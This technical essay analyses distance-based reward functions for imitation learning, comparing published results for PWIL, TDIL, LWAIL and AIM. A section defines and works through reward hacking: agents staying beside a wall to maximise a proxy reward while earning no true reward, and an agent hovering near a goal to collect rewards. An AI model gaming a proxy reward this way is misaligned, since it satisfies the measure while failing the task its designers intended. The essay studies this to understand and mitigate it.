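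Even where every move is reversible, Euclidean distance between features can't always equal step distance. For example, suppose three corridors, each one step long, lead from a junction to A, B and C. Any two of these ends are two steps apart. For the Euclidean distances to match, the junction's features must lie midway between those of A and B, and also midway between those of A and C. B and C would then have the same features, although they are two steps apart.

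This is a minor problem, because a reward usually only has to put distances in the right order. Squared Euclidean distance even gives the exact distances here if the junction is at the origin and A, B and C lie at distance 1 along three perpendicular axes.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that Euclidean distance always fails, but it gives up the premise that the distance doesn't depend on the dynamics. A feature that counts the steps to the exit contains information about walls and one-way streets that the raw coordinates lacked. Someone has to know those dynamics or learn them from data before the reward can use them. Yang and colleagues learn such features from recorded transitions, then apply ordinary Euclidean distance to them.

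### When the reward is for progress

Instead of rewarding the agent for being close, a designer can reward it for getting closer. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a result that seems to make this safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. If $\Phi(s)$ is minus the distance to the nearest expert state, the agent gets a bonus for approaching the demonstration, and the theorem guarantees that the bonus can't make a trap optimal.

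The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over the first $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the term $\gamma\,\Phi(s_1)$ appears with a plus sign in the first step and a minus sign in the second, and so on down the line. If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

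The theorem assumes that a task reward already exists. Imitation learning usually has none, so the bonus is the whole reward and every policy returns exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. In the gridworld, where the agent starts at distance 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying beside the wall earns 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. Walking round to the goal and wandering at random also earn a total of 1. The reward therefore no longer favours staying beside the wall, but it doesn't favour imitating the expert either.

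Two common departures from the formula bring back the ranking and its dependence on geometry. In an episode that stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ remains unless the designer sets the final potential to zero. Without discounting, the return is then the starting distance minus the final distance, so for a given start it depends only on where the agent finishes. The fitness function in Lehman and Stanley's mazes scores agents in the same way. If the agent in the gridworld has fewer than 12 steps, it can't finish anywhere that scores better than where it started.

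The other departure is to leave out the factor $\gamma$ and reward the plain reduction in distance, $d_t - d_{t+1}$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest expert state at time $t$. If the return is discounted, as it usually is, rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} d_t.$$

Apart from the constants $d_0$ and $1-\gamma$, this is the return of an agent penalized by its distance at every step. Rewarding progress therefore gives the same ranking of policies as rewarding closeness. With the six-cell wall and a discount factor of 0.9, staying put has a return of 0 and walking around the wall to the goal has a return of −1.54.

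Shaping can solve the problem if it is added to another reward, such as the sparse reward for taking the expert's action in an expert state. The best policy is then the same as under the sparse reward alone, and the distance only guides learning. But the theorem covers only the best policy, so an agent may still spend much of its early training pressed against the wall, because each step that reduces the distance earns an immediate bonus.

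### Why motion tracking works

The most practical objection is that distance-based rewards have produced some of the best results in simulated and physical robotics. In motion tracking, a simulated character or a robot learns to reproduce a recorded movement. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) set the pattern with *DeepMimic*, which taught simulated characters to walk, kick and do backflips from clips of human motion. At each moment, the reward compares the character with the frame of the clip that belongs to that moment:

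$$r_t = 0.65\,r^{\text{pose}}_t + 0.1\,r^{\text{velocity}}_t + 0.15\,r^{\text{hands, feet}}_t + 0.1\,r^{\text{centre of mass}}_t.$$

Each term is the exponential of the negative of a weighted sum of squared differences in joint angles, joint speeds or positions. The formula is purely geometric and does not depend on what the character can do next.

Nearby states can also be many steps apart even on an open floor. Halfway through a backflip, a character can have the right pose and height but too little spin. It has nothing to push against in the air, so it can't complete the flip and has to land or fall before it can rejoin the clip. The agent still maximises its return. The premise about where it starts and goes fails because of three features of the training.

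The target changes as the clip plays, so an agent can't keep collecting the maximum reward by standing still in a single expert state. This alone wouldn't solve the wall problem, because if a clip ends with the expert standing still beside a wall, an agent on the other side can wait there and stay close to the expert for the rest of the episode.

Episodes also start at random points along the clip, with the character already in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. Some attempts at a backflip begin in mid-air with the right spin, so the agent learns how much reward the later part of the movement earns before it has learned to jump. Without these starts, Peng and colleagues' character did not learn the full backflip.

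The third feature is early termination. The episode ends when the character falls, and the agent receives no reward for the remaining time. Since every reward in the formula is positive, falling lowers the agent's total reward. Early termination also limits the agent's experience of lying on the ground, where some of its joints might still match the clip even though it has no quick way of getting up.

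Work on physical humanoid robots has kept this approach. *ASAP* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which transfers athletes' movements to a humanoid, ends a training episode when the robot strays too far from the reference motion. The limit starts at 1.5 metres and tightens to 0.3 metres as the robot improves. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) starts episodes more often in the parts of a movement where the robot has been failing. DriveMLP's training for cars also uses a moving target and early termination.

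A limit on distance protects the agent only if the limit is smaller than the gap between states that a barrier separates. On an open floor, a robot that stays within 0.3 metres of the expert's path almost always has a short way back to it. In a building with partitions 10 centimetres thick, the robot could stay within the same limit while following the path from the other side of a wall.

PWIL shows that a distance-based reward can work without a target that moves with the clock. Dadashi and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on every twentieth step of a single demonstration, and the humanoid reached an average score above 7000. They note that other work treats the task as solved at 5000, a score that a humanoid can get by standing. PWIL lets each expert step be matched only once, and this rule partly replaces the moving target.

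The conditions were favourable in other ways too. The agent started in roughly the same pose as the expert, the benchmark ends an episode when the humanoid falls, and the floor has no obstacles. Dadashi and colleagues also filled the agent's memory with the expert's states and actions before training, each labelled with the maximum reward. In Chiang and colleagues' gridworld, by contrast, training episodes can begin across the barrier from the goal.

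## What happened to agents trained on these rewards

Researchers usually compare imitation rewards on benchmarks that share most of PWIL's favourable conditions, such as an open floor. Scores on these benchmarks show how well a distance-based reward works in ordinary use, but the benchmarks are a weak test of how it works near a wall.

### Five locomotion tasks with one demonstration

Chiang and colleagues compared PWIL with TDIL, their reachability-based reward, on five simulated robots. They trained agents with each method for 3 million steps, using one demonstration and five random seeds per task. Each run's score is the true return of its best checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training. The researchers also added a behavioural cloning loss to TDIL in all five tasks and to PWIL in four.

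| Task | PWIL | PWIL with cloning | TDIL reward alone | TDIL with cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,460 | 4,679 | 12,630 | 15,666 | 15,251 |
| Hopper | 3,849 | not reported | 3,890 | 4,115 | 4,114 |
| Ant | 5,579 | 5,925 | 3,995 | 6,434 | 6,561 |
| Humanoid | 5,499 | 5,294 | 5,575 | 5,758 | 5,855 |
| Walker2d | 3,391 | 5,489 | 6,281 | 6,312 | 6,123 |

PWIL reached 94 percent of the expert's score on Hopper and Humanoid, 85 percent on Ant, 75 percent on HalfCheetah and 55 percent on Walker2d. TDIL with cloning reached at least 98 percent on every task. Chiang and colleagues write that PWIL fell short "possibly" because Euclidean distance fails to capture the dynamics. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods differ in much more than the distance. PWIL compares both states and actions and doesn't reuse an expert step after matching it, while TDIL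 compares only states and can match the same ones repeatedly.

The advantage of reachability mostly disappears in the two columns without cloning, which are the fairer comparison. TDIL's reward alone is slightly ahead on three tasks and behind on Ant, and the difference is larger than the spread between seeds only on Walker2d. On Walker2d, adding cloning to PWIL closes about 70 percent of its gap to TDIL with cloning, although the distance formula stays the same. On HalfCheetah, the same addition cuts PWIL's score by more than half.

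Methods without a distance formula also scored below the expert. CFIL, which compares the two distributions with a divergence, scored 2,402 on Walker2d, less than PWIL. GAIL scored 554.

A cleaner experiment in the same paper mixes TDIL's reward with GAIL's. With GAIL's reward alone, the agent scored 1,769 on Walker2d and 1,826 on Humanoid. When TDIL's reward made up a tenth of the total, the scores rose to 6,334 and 6,302. This shows that a dense reward helps a lot when there is only one demonstration. Chiang and colleagues don't report a run with a Euclidean reward in the same mixture, which would test whether the dense reward has to measure reachability.

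PWIL's results also vary between laboratories. Dadashi and colleagues report near-expert performance from a single demonstration on all their tasks, though they used different expert demonstrations. Yang and colleagues ran another implementation for 1 million steps. It reached about 24 percent of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 79 percent on Walker2d, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. If a mismatch between Euclidean distance and a robot's dynamics caused the shortfall, the same robot should do worst for both Chiang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. Of the four robots that both groups used, Walker2d did worst in Chiang's study and HalfCheetah did worst in Yang's.

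Dadashi and colleagues' ablations show that performance also depends on parts of the method other than the distance formula. When they kept the formula but let the agent match the same expert step any number of times, performance dropped significantly on Ant, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In another variant, they didn't fill the agent's memory with expert data before training, and performance dropped significantly on Walker2d and Ant.

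The results are less clear for a manipulation task. Chiang and colleagues trained a simulated hand to undo a latch and open a door, and began each test with five random actions to push the hand off the expert's path. TDIL succeeded every time, while f-IRL (another method based on a divergence) and CFIL mostly failed. Chiang and colleagues write that TDIL also beat PWIL, but their published curves don't include PWIL. Dadashi and colleagues had earlier solved a similar door task consistently with PWIL, but they used 25 human demonstrations, far more data than in the TDIL test, and measured distances between learned image features.

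### One algorithm with and without a learned metric

Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating the metric's effect. Their method, LWAIL, trains a Wasserstein critic on features that a network has learned from recorded transitions. They also ran it without those features, so the critic's gradient penalty applied to raw coordinates. Both versions used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and one demonstration containing only states.

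They tested both versions in two mazes from a set called maze2d, where the agent pushes a ball to a goal. They added random noise to the starting state to move the agent off the demonstration. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100, and scores can exceed 100.

| Maze | Standard deviation of start noise | Learned features | Raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 144.6 | 117.9 |
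| Medium | 0.2 | 143.4 | −17.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 135.1 | −17.0 |
| Large | 0 | 156.7 | 148.3 |
| Large | 0.2 | 157.0 | −11.1 |
| Large | 0.5 | 157.1 | −11.1 |

The agent with raw coordinates does well from unperturbed starts in both mazes, even with walls. We'd expect this from the earlier result that an agent able to copy the expert does best by copying it, whatever the metric. Yang and colleagues accept that result in principle, given infinite data and perfect training. But from perturbed starts, the agent with raw coordinates does worse than a random policy.

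The failure therefore appears where the argument implies it should, but probably not for the reason the gridworld illustrates. Corridors and walls in maze2d are one unit wide, so a shift of about 0.2 usually leaves the ball in the same corridor and is far too small to put it across a wall. The way back to the expert's path is then short and open, and an agent that merely preferred nearby expert states should find it.

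The scores at each noise level are also almost identical across seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04. Every run failed in much the same way, which could mean that every agent reached the same trap or that training broke down whenever the starts varied, but the scores can't distinguish between the two. It is also unclear from the description whether the agent trained from perturbed starts or met them only in the test. If it met them only in the test, the policy may have generalised badly to states it had never trained on.

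The learned features change the critic's inputs as well as the metric. The network that produces them also learned from random exploration of the maze, data that the version with raw coordinates never received.

A second test used a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze called antmaze. LWAIL scored 34.8 with the learned features and 0.03 without them. Euclidean distance alone does not explain the low score, because WDAIL, the earlier Wasserstein method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, has a Euclidean ground metric and scored 31.0. The difference between 31.0 and 34.8 is smaller than the spread between seeds, though WDAIL also received the expert's actions and LWAIL did not. SMODICE, which compares distributions with a divergence, had the best score in the comparison, 44.4, so an agent can do well in this maze without a ground metric.

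On open-floor locomotion, Yang and colleagues also tried replacing their features with those from PW-DICE and from CURL. PW-DICE, an offline method by Yan, Schwing and Wang, trains a network to give successive states similar features. CURL trains a network to give a state and a noisy copy of it similar features, so it doesn't use the order of states.

| Features | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
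|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| PW-DICE | 110.6 | 46.1 | 106.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CURL | 105.7 | 87.6 | 103.0 | 52.0 | 87.1 |
| None | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |

CURL's features account for about half of the average improvement and more than 90 percent of the improvement on Walker2d. Since CURL doesn't learn from transitions, that part of the gain probably comes from features that are easier for a network to use, which is one of the two practical benefits that Yang and colleagues claim for an embedding. On Ant, both sets of features that use transitions score far higher than CURL's. This is the best evidence in the table that information about the dynamics helps, although Ant's floor has no walls.

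The largest gap outside the mazes is on a task where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup attached to it by a string. LWAIL scored 84.9 with the learned features and 14.8 without them. This task fits the argument well, because a ball just under the cup is very close to a ball inside it but has to swing out and over the rim to get in. But Yang and colleagues report only the scores, so we don't know whether the failing agent left the ball hanging under the cup.

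The learned features don't help every method. When Yang and colleagues added them to WDAIL, its average on the four locomotion tasks fell from 89.9 to 53.0, and its score on Ant fell from 87.6 to 3.4. They conclude that the features work best with their own framework and with TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm they use. Replacing TD3 with PPO, another common algorithm, lowered LWAIL's average from 99.1 to 24.9, about three times the loss from removing the features.

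### Choosing a policy without the true reward

All these scores use the true reward, which people who need imitation learning usually don't have. They have to rely on the imitation reward, or something related to it, to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to use. A trapping state makes these signals misleading. In the gridworld with the six-cell wall and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent that stays put has the higher imitation return, and no one could tell from the training log that it never reached the goal.

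Chiang and colleagues measured how much return a user would lose by choosing checkpoints without knowing their returns. For PWIL, they used the indicator suggested in the PWIL paper, the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. CFIL has no such indicator, so they chose the checkpoint with the lowest policy loss, which training minimises. The table gives the average drop in return compared with the best checkpoint in the run.

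| Task | PWIL | CFIL | TDIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Hopper | 31% | 4% | 4% |
| Ant | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 18% | 3% | 4% |
| Walker2d | 45% | 50% | 3% |

On Walker2d, a 45 percent loss would reduce PWIL's score from 3,391 to about 1,900, less than a third of the expert's. Relying on the Wasserstein distance may lower scores even more than this, because Chiang and colleagues report the better of two results for each competing method, one from the checkpoint its indicator selects and one from the last checkpoint of the run.

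However, the losses in the table depend on how steady training was as well as on the indicators. Any blind choice will lose a lot if a policy's performance swings up and down during training, but almost any rule will lose little if the policy improves steadily and stays good. TDIL's training was the steadiest. CFIL's indicator measures neither distance nor reachability, yet CFIL lost no more than 7 percent on four of the five tasks.

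TDIL's own reward would also have been a poor guide without a correction. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the agent's total TDIL reward rose and then fell during training, while its true return did not follow that pattern. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the network that judges reachability, which becomes more accurate, and therefore less generous, as training goes on. They correct for it by dividing the agent's total by the expert's total under the same network:

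$$r_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\sum_t R_{\text{TDIL}}(s_t, a_t)}{\sum_t R_{\text{TDIL}}(s^e_t, a^e_t)}.$$

If the network scores everything 20 percent too low, the error cancels. The losses of 2 to 4 percent come from this ratio. So measuring reachability isn't enough to give a reward that tracks progress.

Dadashi and colleagues view the Wasserstein distance more favourably and recommend it as a measure of success when the true reward is unknown. In their experiments, the distance fell as the agents learned. They also used it to compare PWIL with DAC, an improved version of GAIL. PWIL had a smaller distance and a higher score on Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, and a larger distance and a lower score on a reaching task. On HalfCheetah it had a higher score at a similar distance, and on Walker2d it had a smaller distance and a similar score. Distance and score never ranked the two methods in opposite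 orders. The distance may therefore be accurate enough to compare two methods but too coarse to pick the best checkpoint within one run.

A critic's reward can also be unreliable. Yang and colleagues plotted it against the true reward during one training run per task. Without the learned features, the critic's reward fluctuated on HalfCheetah and dropped suddenly on Walker2d and Ant. On Ant it was also less closely related to the true reward.

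### Whether the trapped agent is reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well on a proxy, an imperfect substitute for the true reward, but badly on the true reward itself. The usual example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. A distance-based imitation reward is a proxy because it stands in for a task reward that nobody has written down.

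Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

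In words, switching from one policy to the other improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other. The gridworld with the six-cell wall is a direct example. Let the true reward be 1 for every step that ends in the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Policy | Return under the distance reward | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the wall | 3.68 | 0 |
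| Walk round to the goal | 3.41 | 2.82 |

The trapped agent therefore meets the definition, but under that definition almost any two rewards are hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other.

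By this standard, a distance reward is hackable even on a grid with no wall. An agent that stays beside the goal forever earns more distance reward than one that wanders far away and occasionally visits the goal, but only the second earns any true reward.

The wall matters if we compare only two policies, staying put and taking the shortest route to the goal. Without a wall, the shortest route is better under both rewards, returning 10 under each. With the six-cell wall, the better policy depends on which reward is used. With the wall still in place but a discount factor of 0.99, walking round it is better under both rewards, returning 89.6 under the distance reward and 88.6 under the true one.

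The theorem applies to PWIL if the state includes a record of the remaining expert steps. PWIL's reward depends on which expert steps the agent has already used up, so this record is needed to make the reward depend only on the current state and action.

### A definition with a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a later definition that requires more than a single pair of policies. It uses a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ visits. The proxy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

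Whether the trapped agent is reward hacking under the later definition depends on the reference policy. If that policy starts beside the six-cell wall and walks around it to the goal, the distance reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98 over its discounted steps, because both are low on the detour and both are 1 at the goal. But the best policy under the distance reward is to stay put, which earns no true reward, while the reference policy earns 2.82. This is therefore reward hacking under the later definition too. The problem can't be seen from the correlation, which covers only the states and actions of an agent that leaves and so doesn't measure what an agent would earn by staying.

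If the expert is the reference policy, the definition of hacking doesn't apply. Every state the expert visits is an expert state, so the distance reward is 1 at every step, and a constant doesn't correlate with anything. If the reference is a cloned policy that gets stuck at the same wall, the trapped agent does no worse than the reference, so its behaviour doesn't count as hacking.

As a remedy, *Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising the agent when its occupancy differs from that of the reference policy. The penalty uses the $\chi^2$ divergence, which becomes infinite if the agent does something the reference never does. It is computed with a discriminator network, a technique borrowed from GAIL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's weight as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation and $\sigma$ is the standard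 deviation of the proxy reward. In the gridworld, the reference that walks round the wall never chooses to stay in the starting cell, so any positive weight rules out staying there. This works only because the reference policy already solves the task. In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, which use reward-hacking benchmarks, the penalty improved the true return in every environment.

The two definitions also differ on an agent that gets stuck because it never finds the better route. With a six-cell wall and a discount factor of 0.99, walking around the wall is the best policy under the distance reward, so getting stuck is not hacking under the later definition. Skalse and colleagues deliberately count as hacking any step of a search that raises the proxy and lowers the true return. An agent that starts by moving at random occasionally reaches the goal. If training then teaches it to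 stay beside the wall, its distance reward rises and its true return drops to zero, which is hacking under their definition.

The checkpoint results are better evidence than the benchmark scores that PWIL's agents were hacking their reward. The benchmark scores alone don't show this, since a low true return can also come with a low imitation reward. The checkpoint with the smallest Wasserstein distance was, on average, at least 13 to 45 percent worse than the best one in the same run. Apart from measurement noise, the distance and the true reward therefore rank these two policies in opposite orders. This makes the pair hackable with respect to the distance, but only probably with respect to PWIL's reward, which differs from the Wasserstein distance because it uses a greedy match and an exponential.

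Skalse and colleagues suggest using rewards learned from demonstrations to help train a policy instead of treating them as specifications to optimise, though they add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion. ROT and FISH already use distance rewards in this way. PWIL does too when combined with the cloning loss, but adding that loss raised its score on only two of the four robots tested.

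## Rewards that measure reachability

When the reward uses Euclidean distance, the agent in the gridworld stays beside the wall because the way round leads through cells with lower rewards. Step distance, $n(s)$, is the smallest number of actions that takes the agent from state $s$ to any expert state. If the reward is $\exp(-n(s))$ instead, it increases along the same route.

### The ideal reward

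Suppose every action has a certain outcome and some route leads from $s$ to the demonstration. The first action on the shortest route then lowers $n(s)$ by exactly one. Beside the six-cell wall, the agent is 13 steps from the goal. Each correct step multiplies the reward by $e \approx 2.72$, even while the agent is climbing away from the goal:

| Cell | Euclidean distance | Reward | Step distance | Reward |
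|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 1.00 | 0.368 | 13 | 0.000002 |
| (0,3) | 3.16 | 0.042 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| (0,6) | 6.08 | 0.002 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| (1,3) | 3.00 | 0.050 | 3 | 0.050 |
| (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.368 |
| (1,0), the goal | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under this reward, no discount factor makes staying in the starting cell better than taking the detour. After $t$ steps, no policy can have brought the agent closer than $13 - t$ steps. The detour is the shortest route, so it always achieves that minimum and earns at least as much as any other policy at every step. The same argument works for any reward that falls as step distance grows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour returns 3.02 and staying put returns 0.00002.

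The exponential is a poor choice at this distance because the first correct step adds only 4 millionths to the reward. With $-n(s)$ as the reward, each correct step adds 1. With $\gamma^{n(s)}$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the first correct step raises the reward from 0.25 to 0.28.

The ideal reward depends on $n(s)$, which can be hard to compute. Durugkar and colleagues show that when outcomes are certain, $\gamma^{n}$ is the value of a state $n$ steps from the goal, for an agent that receives a reward only on arrival. Computing the ideal reward therefore requires solving the problem of getting back to the demonstration. On a small grid, a program can compute $n(s)$ for every cell by working outwards from the expert states. It can't do this for a robot with dozens of continuous features and an unknown transition function, so practical methods learn an approximation from experience.

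Even with step distance, an agent trained on a nearest-state reward can stop at the first expert state it reaches, because the reward ignores the order of the expert's states. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) defines a reward of this kind as the negative of the distance to the closest expert state. The formula can use any distance measure, including a learned step distance.

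### A classifier for single moves

TDIL, the method of Chiang and colleagues, asks only whether one action is enough. They define the expert proximity as the set of states from which a single action can lead to an expert state. A network called the transition discriminator, $D_\phi(s, s')$, estimates whether the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Its ideal output is 1 if the move is possible at all and 0 otherwise. The reward adds up this output over all the expert states $s^e_i$:

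$$R_{\text{TDIL}}(s_t, a_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\left[\sum_i D_\phi(s_{t+1}, s^e_i)\right].$$

The formula looks at the state the action leads to, $s_{t+1}$, so the agent earns the reward for entering the expert proximity. It can do this from two actions away. Training the discriminator needs no map of the environment, and it runs alongside the reinforcement learning:

1. The agent acts and stores its transitions in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
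2. The discriminator trains on pairs of states from the buffer. Two states that followed each other are a positive example. The negative examples are pairs of randomly chosen states, and real transitions with their order reversed.
3. A slowly changing copy of the discriminator computes rewards for a batch of the agent's and the expert's transitions.
4. Soft actor-critic uses these rewards to update the policy.

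The reversed pairs are meant to teach the discriminator direction. With random pairs alone, it could classify most pairs correctly by checking whether the two states are close together, so it would again rely on geometric distance. A simulated robot's state includes its velocity, so a reversed transition is nearly always impossible because the robot would have to move against its own velocity. Chiang and colleagues found that leaving out the reversed pairs made a clear difference only on Humanoid, the most complex robot, where the discriminator misjudged many more reversed pairs.

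For the six-cell wall with a perfect discriminator, staying at the start earns no reward, because the wall blocks the only move to an expert state. The first eleven steps of the detour also earn nothing. Entering the cell above the goal earns 1. Entering the goal earns 2, because one action from there can lead either to the goal again or to the expert state beside it. The middle cell of the expert's three-cell path earns 3.

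So an agent with this reward alone would get round the wall, walk past the goal and settle in the middle of the path. TDIL needs a second source of information about what to do once the agent is on the path. One version adds a behavioural cloning loss. The other mixes in GAIL's reward:

$$R_{\text{agg}} = \beta R_{\text{GAIL}} + (1-\beta) R_{\text{TDIL}}.$$

Chiang and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.9$ after a search and report expert-level performance on their simulated robots for values from 0.1 to 0.9.

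### What a one-step classifier misses

TDIL removes the trap by making the reward zero on the wrong side of the wall, but the reward then gives the agent no direction there. The critic has to propagate value back from the first rewarded cell over eleven unrewarded steps, as it does with a sparse reward. The rewarded region is only slightly wider than the demonstration.

In a continuous space, that widening may not give the region any volume, although Chiang and colleagues argue that a larger set of rewarded states can solve the measure-zero problem. HalfCheetah, for example, has 17 state features and 6 action features. With smooth, deterministic dynamics, the states from which one action leads exactly to a given expert state form a set of at most 6 dimensions, and two actions give at most 12. Neither set has any volume in a 17-dimensional space. In practice, TDIL's reward is denser than this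 because a network's output changes gradually and near misses also score above zero, so part of the density comes from closeness in coordinates.

Their proposed extension looks further ahead. A discriminator $D^{(k)}$ would estimate whether some sequence of $k$ actions leads from one state to another, and the reward would be a weighted sum over $k$. If the agent is allowed to stay put, a state at step distance $n$ is reachable in exactly $k$ actions for every $k \ge n$. With perfect discriminators for $k = 1$ to $K$ and equal weights, the sum for one expert state is

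$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} D^{(k)} = K - n + 1 \quad \text{for } 1 \le n \le K,$$

and 0 further out. Each correct step within range then adds 1, just as the ideal reward $-n(s)$ does. Chiang and colleagues describe this version in an appendix and leave it for future work. It would need examples of longer routes, and random pairs would become less reliable as negative examples, because more of them are reachable within $k$ actions.

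Unreliable negatives are already a difficulty with one step. On a grid, most moves are reversible, so reversing a real transition often produces another possible one and labels it impossible. The training loss gives positive examples a weight of $\alpha$ and negative examples a weight of $1-\alpha$. If a pair of states turns up with density $p^+$ among the positives and $p^-$ among the negatives, the best output for it is

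$$D = \frac{\alpha\, p^+}{\alpha\, p^+ + (1-\alpha)\, p^-}.$$

If half the negatives are reversed transitions and the agent makes a move equally often in both directions, then $p^- = p^+/2$, ignoring the random negatives. The output is 0.67 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.995 with $\alpha = 0.99$. Chiang and colleagues found that 0.99 worked well in every environment, while lower values slowed learning in some.

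The weight can't fully correct for an imbalance in the agent's past moves. If the agent has moved from A to B a hundred times for every time it went from B to A, the output for going from B to A is 0.66 with $\alpha = 0.99$ and 0.02 with $\alpha = 0.5$. If it has never gone from B to A, the output tends to zero even if the move is easy. This matters for an agent that keeps drifting off the demonstration and rarely comes back, because it has to learn to return, and that move is labeled impossible in the training data.

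A high $\alpha$ also makes it harder for the network to learn that a thin wall separates nearby states. No positive example crosses the wall, but many join states just as close together on the same side. The network can learn the difference only from negative examples that straddle the wall. Random pairs seldom do, and each negative has 1/99 the weight of a positive. Chiang and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 98.8 percent on each type of training pair. They didn't measure accuracy separately on pairs that are close but blocked, where a mistake would recreate the trap.

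### A critic limited by the agent's own moves

Yang and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty makes Wasserstein critics use Euclidean distance. Durugkar and colleagues replace that penalty in Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation (AIM). Their ground metric, the time-step metric, is the expected number of steps to the goal under the agent's current policy, and it can be asymmetric.

AIM trains agents to reach a given goal $g$ and uses no demonstrations. The target distribution has all its mass on $g$, so the Wasserstein distance is simply the agent's average step distance from the goal, weighted by occupancy. Estimating the step distances directly would be as hard as evaluating the policy. The dual form avoids this, because the critic $f$ needs only a limit on how fast its values may change. AIM limits the change on each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$, by minimising

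$$-f(g) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}[f(s)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')}\left[\max\left(|f(s) - f(s')| - 1,\; 0\right)^2\right].$$

The first two terms raise the critic's value at the goal and lower it where the agent spends its time. The last penalises any change of more than 1 in a single move. To see why a limit on single moves is enough, follow the agent from its start $s_0$ to the goal, which it reaches after $T$ steps:

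$$|f(g) - f(s_0)| \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} |f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)|\right] \le \mathbb{E}[T].$$

The proof for the gradient penalty uses a straight line through the wall, while AIM's uses the agent's path around it. Across the six-cell wall, a Euclidean critic's values can differ by at most 1. AIM's values can differ by 13 if the agent takes the shortest route, because they can drop by 1 with each step away from the goal.

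Durugkar and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where the goal is inside a room and the agent has to find the doorway. With AIM's reward, the agent learned to reach the goal within 100 updates. With the sparse reward, it had not done so after 500. Using the negative Euclidean distance to the goal as the reward also failed, even with up to five times as much experience. This supports Chiang and colleagues' gridworld result with a different learning algorithm and layout.

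They then changed how the grid works. In one version, wind blows agents downwards in six columns, so upward moves fail 40 percent of the time. In another, an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one, and its coordinates jump by nine in a single step. AIM handled both changes, and adapted better than a critic with a gradient penalty. On three of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, it did about as well as a reward based on straight-line distance, which is a good guide in those tasks because it is proportional to the number of steps the arm needs.

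AIM's reward is $f(s') - b$, where $f$ is the critic and $b$ is its highest value. The reward is never positive, so an agent loses nothing by ending the episode at the goal. The AIM paper also tested FAIRL, an imitation method, on the robot arm, where it failed until its rewards were rescaled to be always negative. The paper suggests that the agent had been hovering near the goal to collect positive rewards.

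When outcomes are uncertain, minimising the Wasserstein distance also makes the agent avoid risk. For a trip of random length $T$ to the goal, their formula for the distance simplifies to

$$W = \mathbb{E}[T] - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\right).$$

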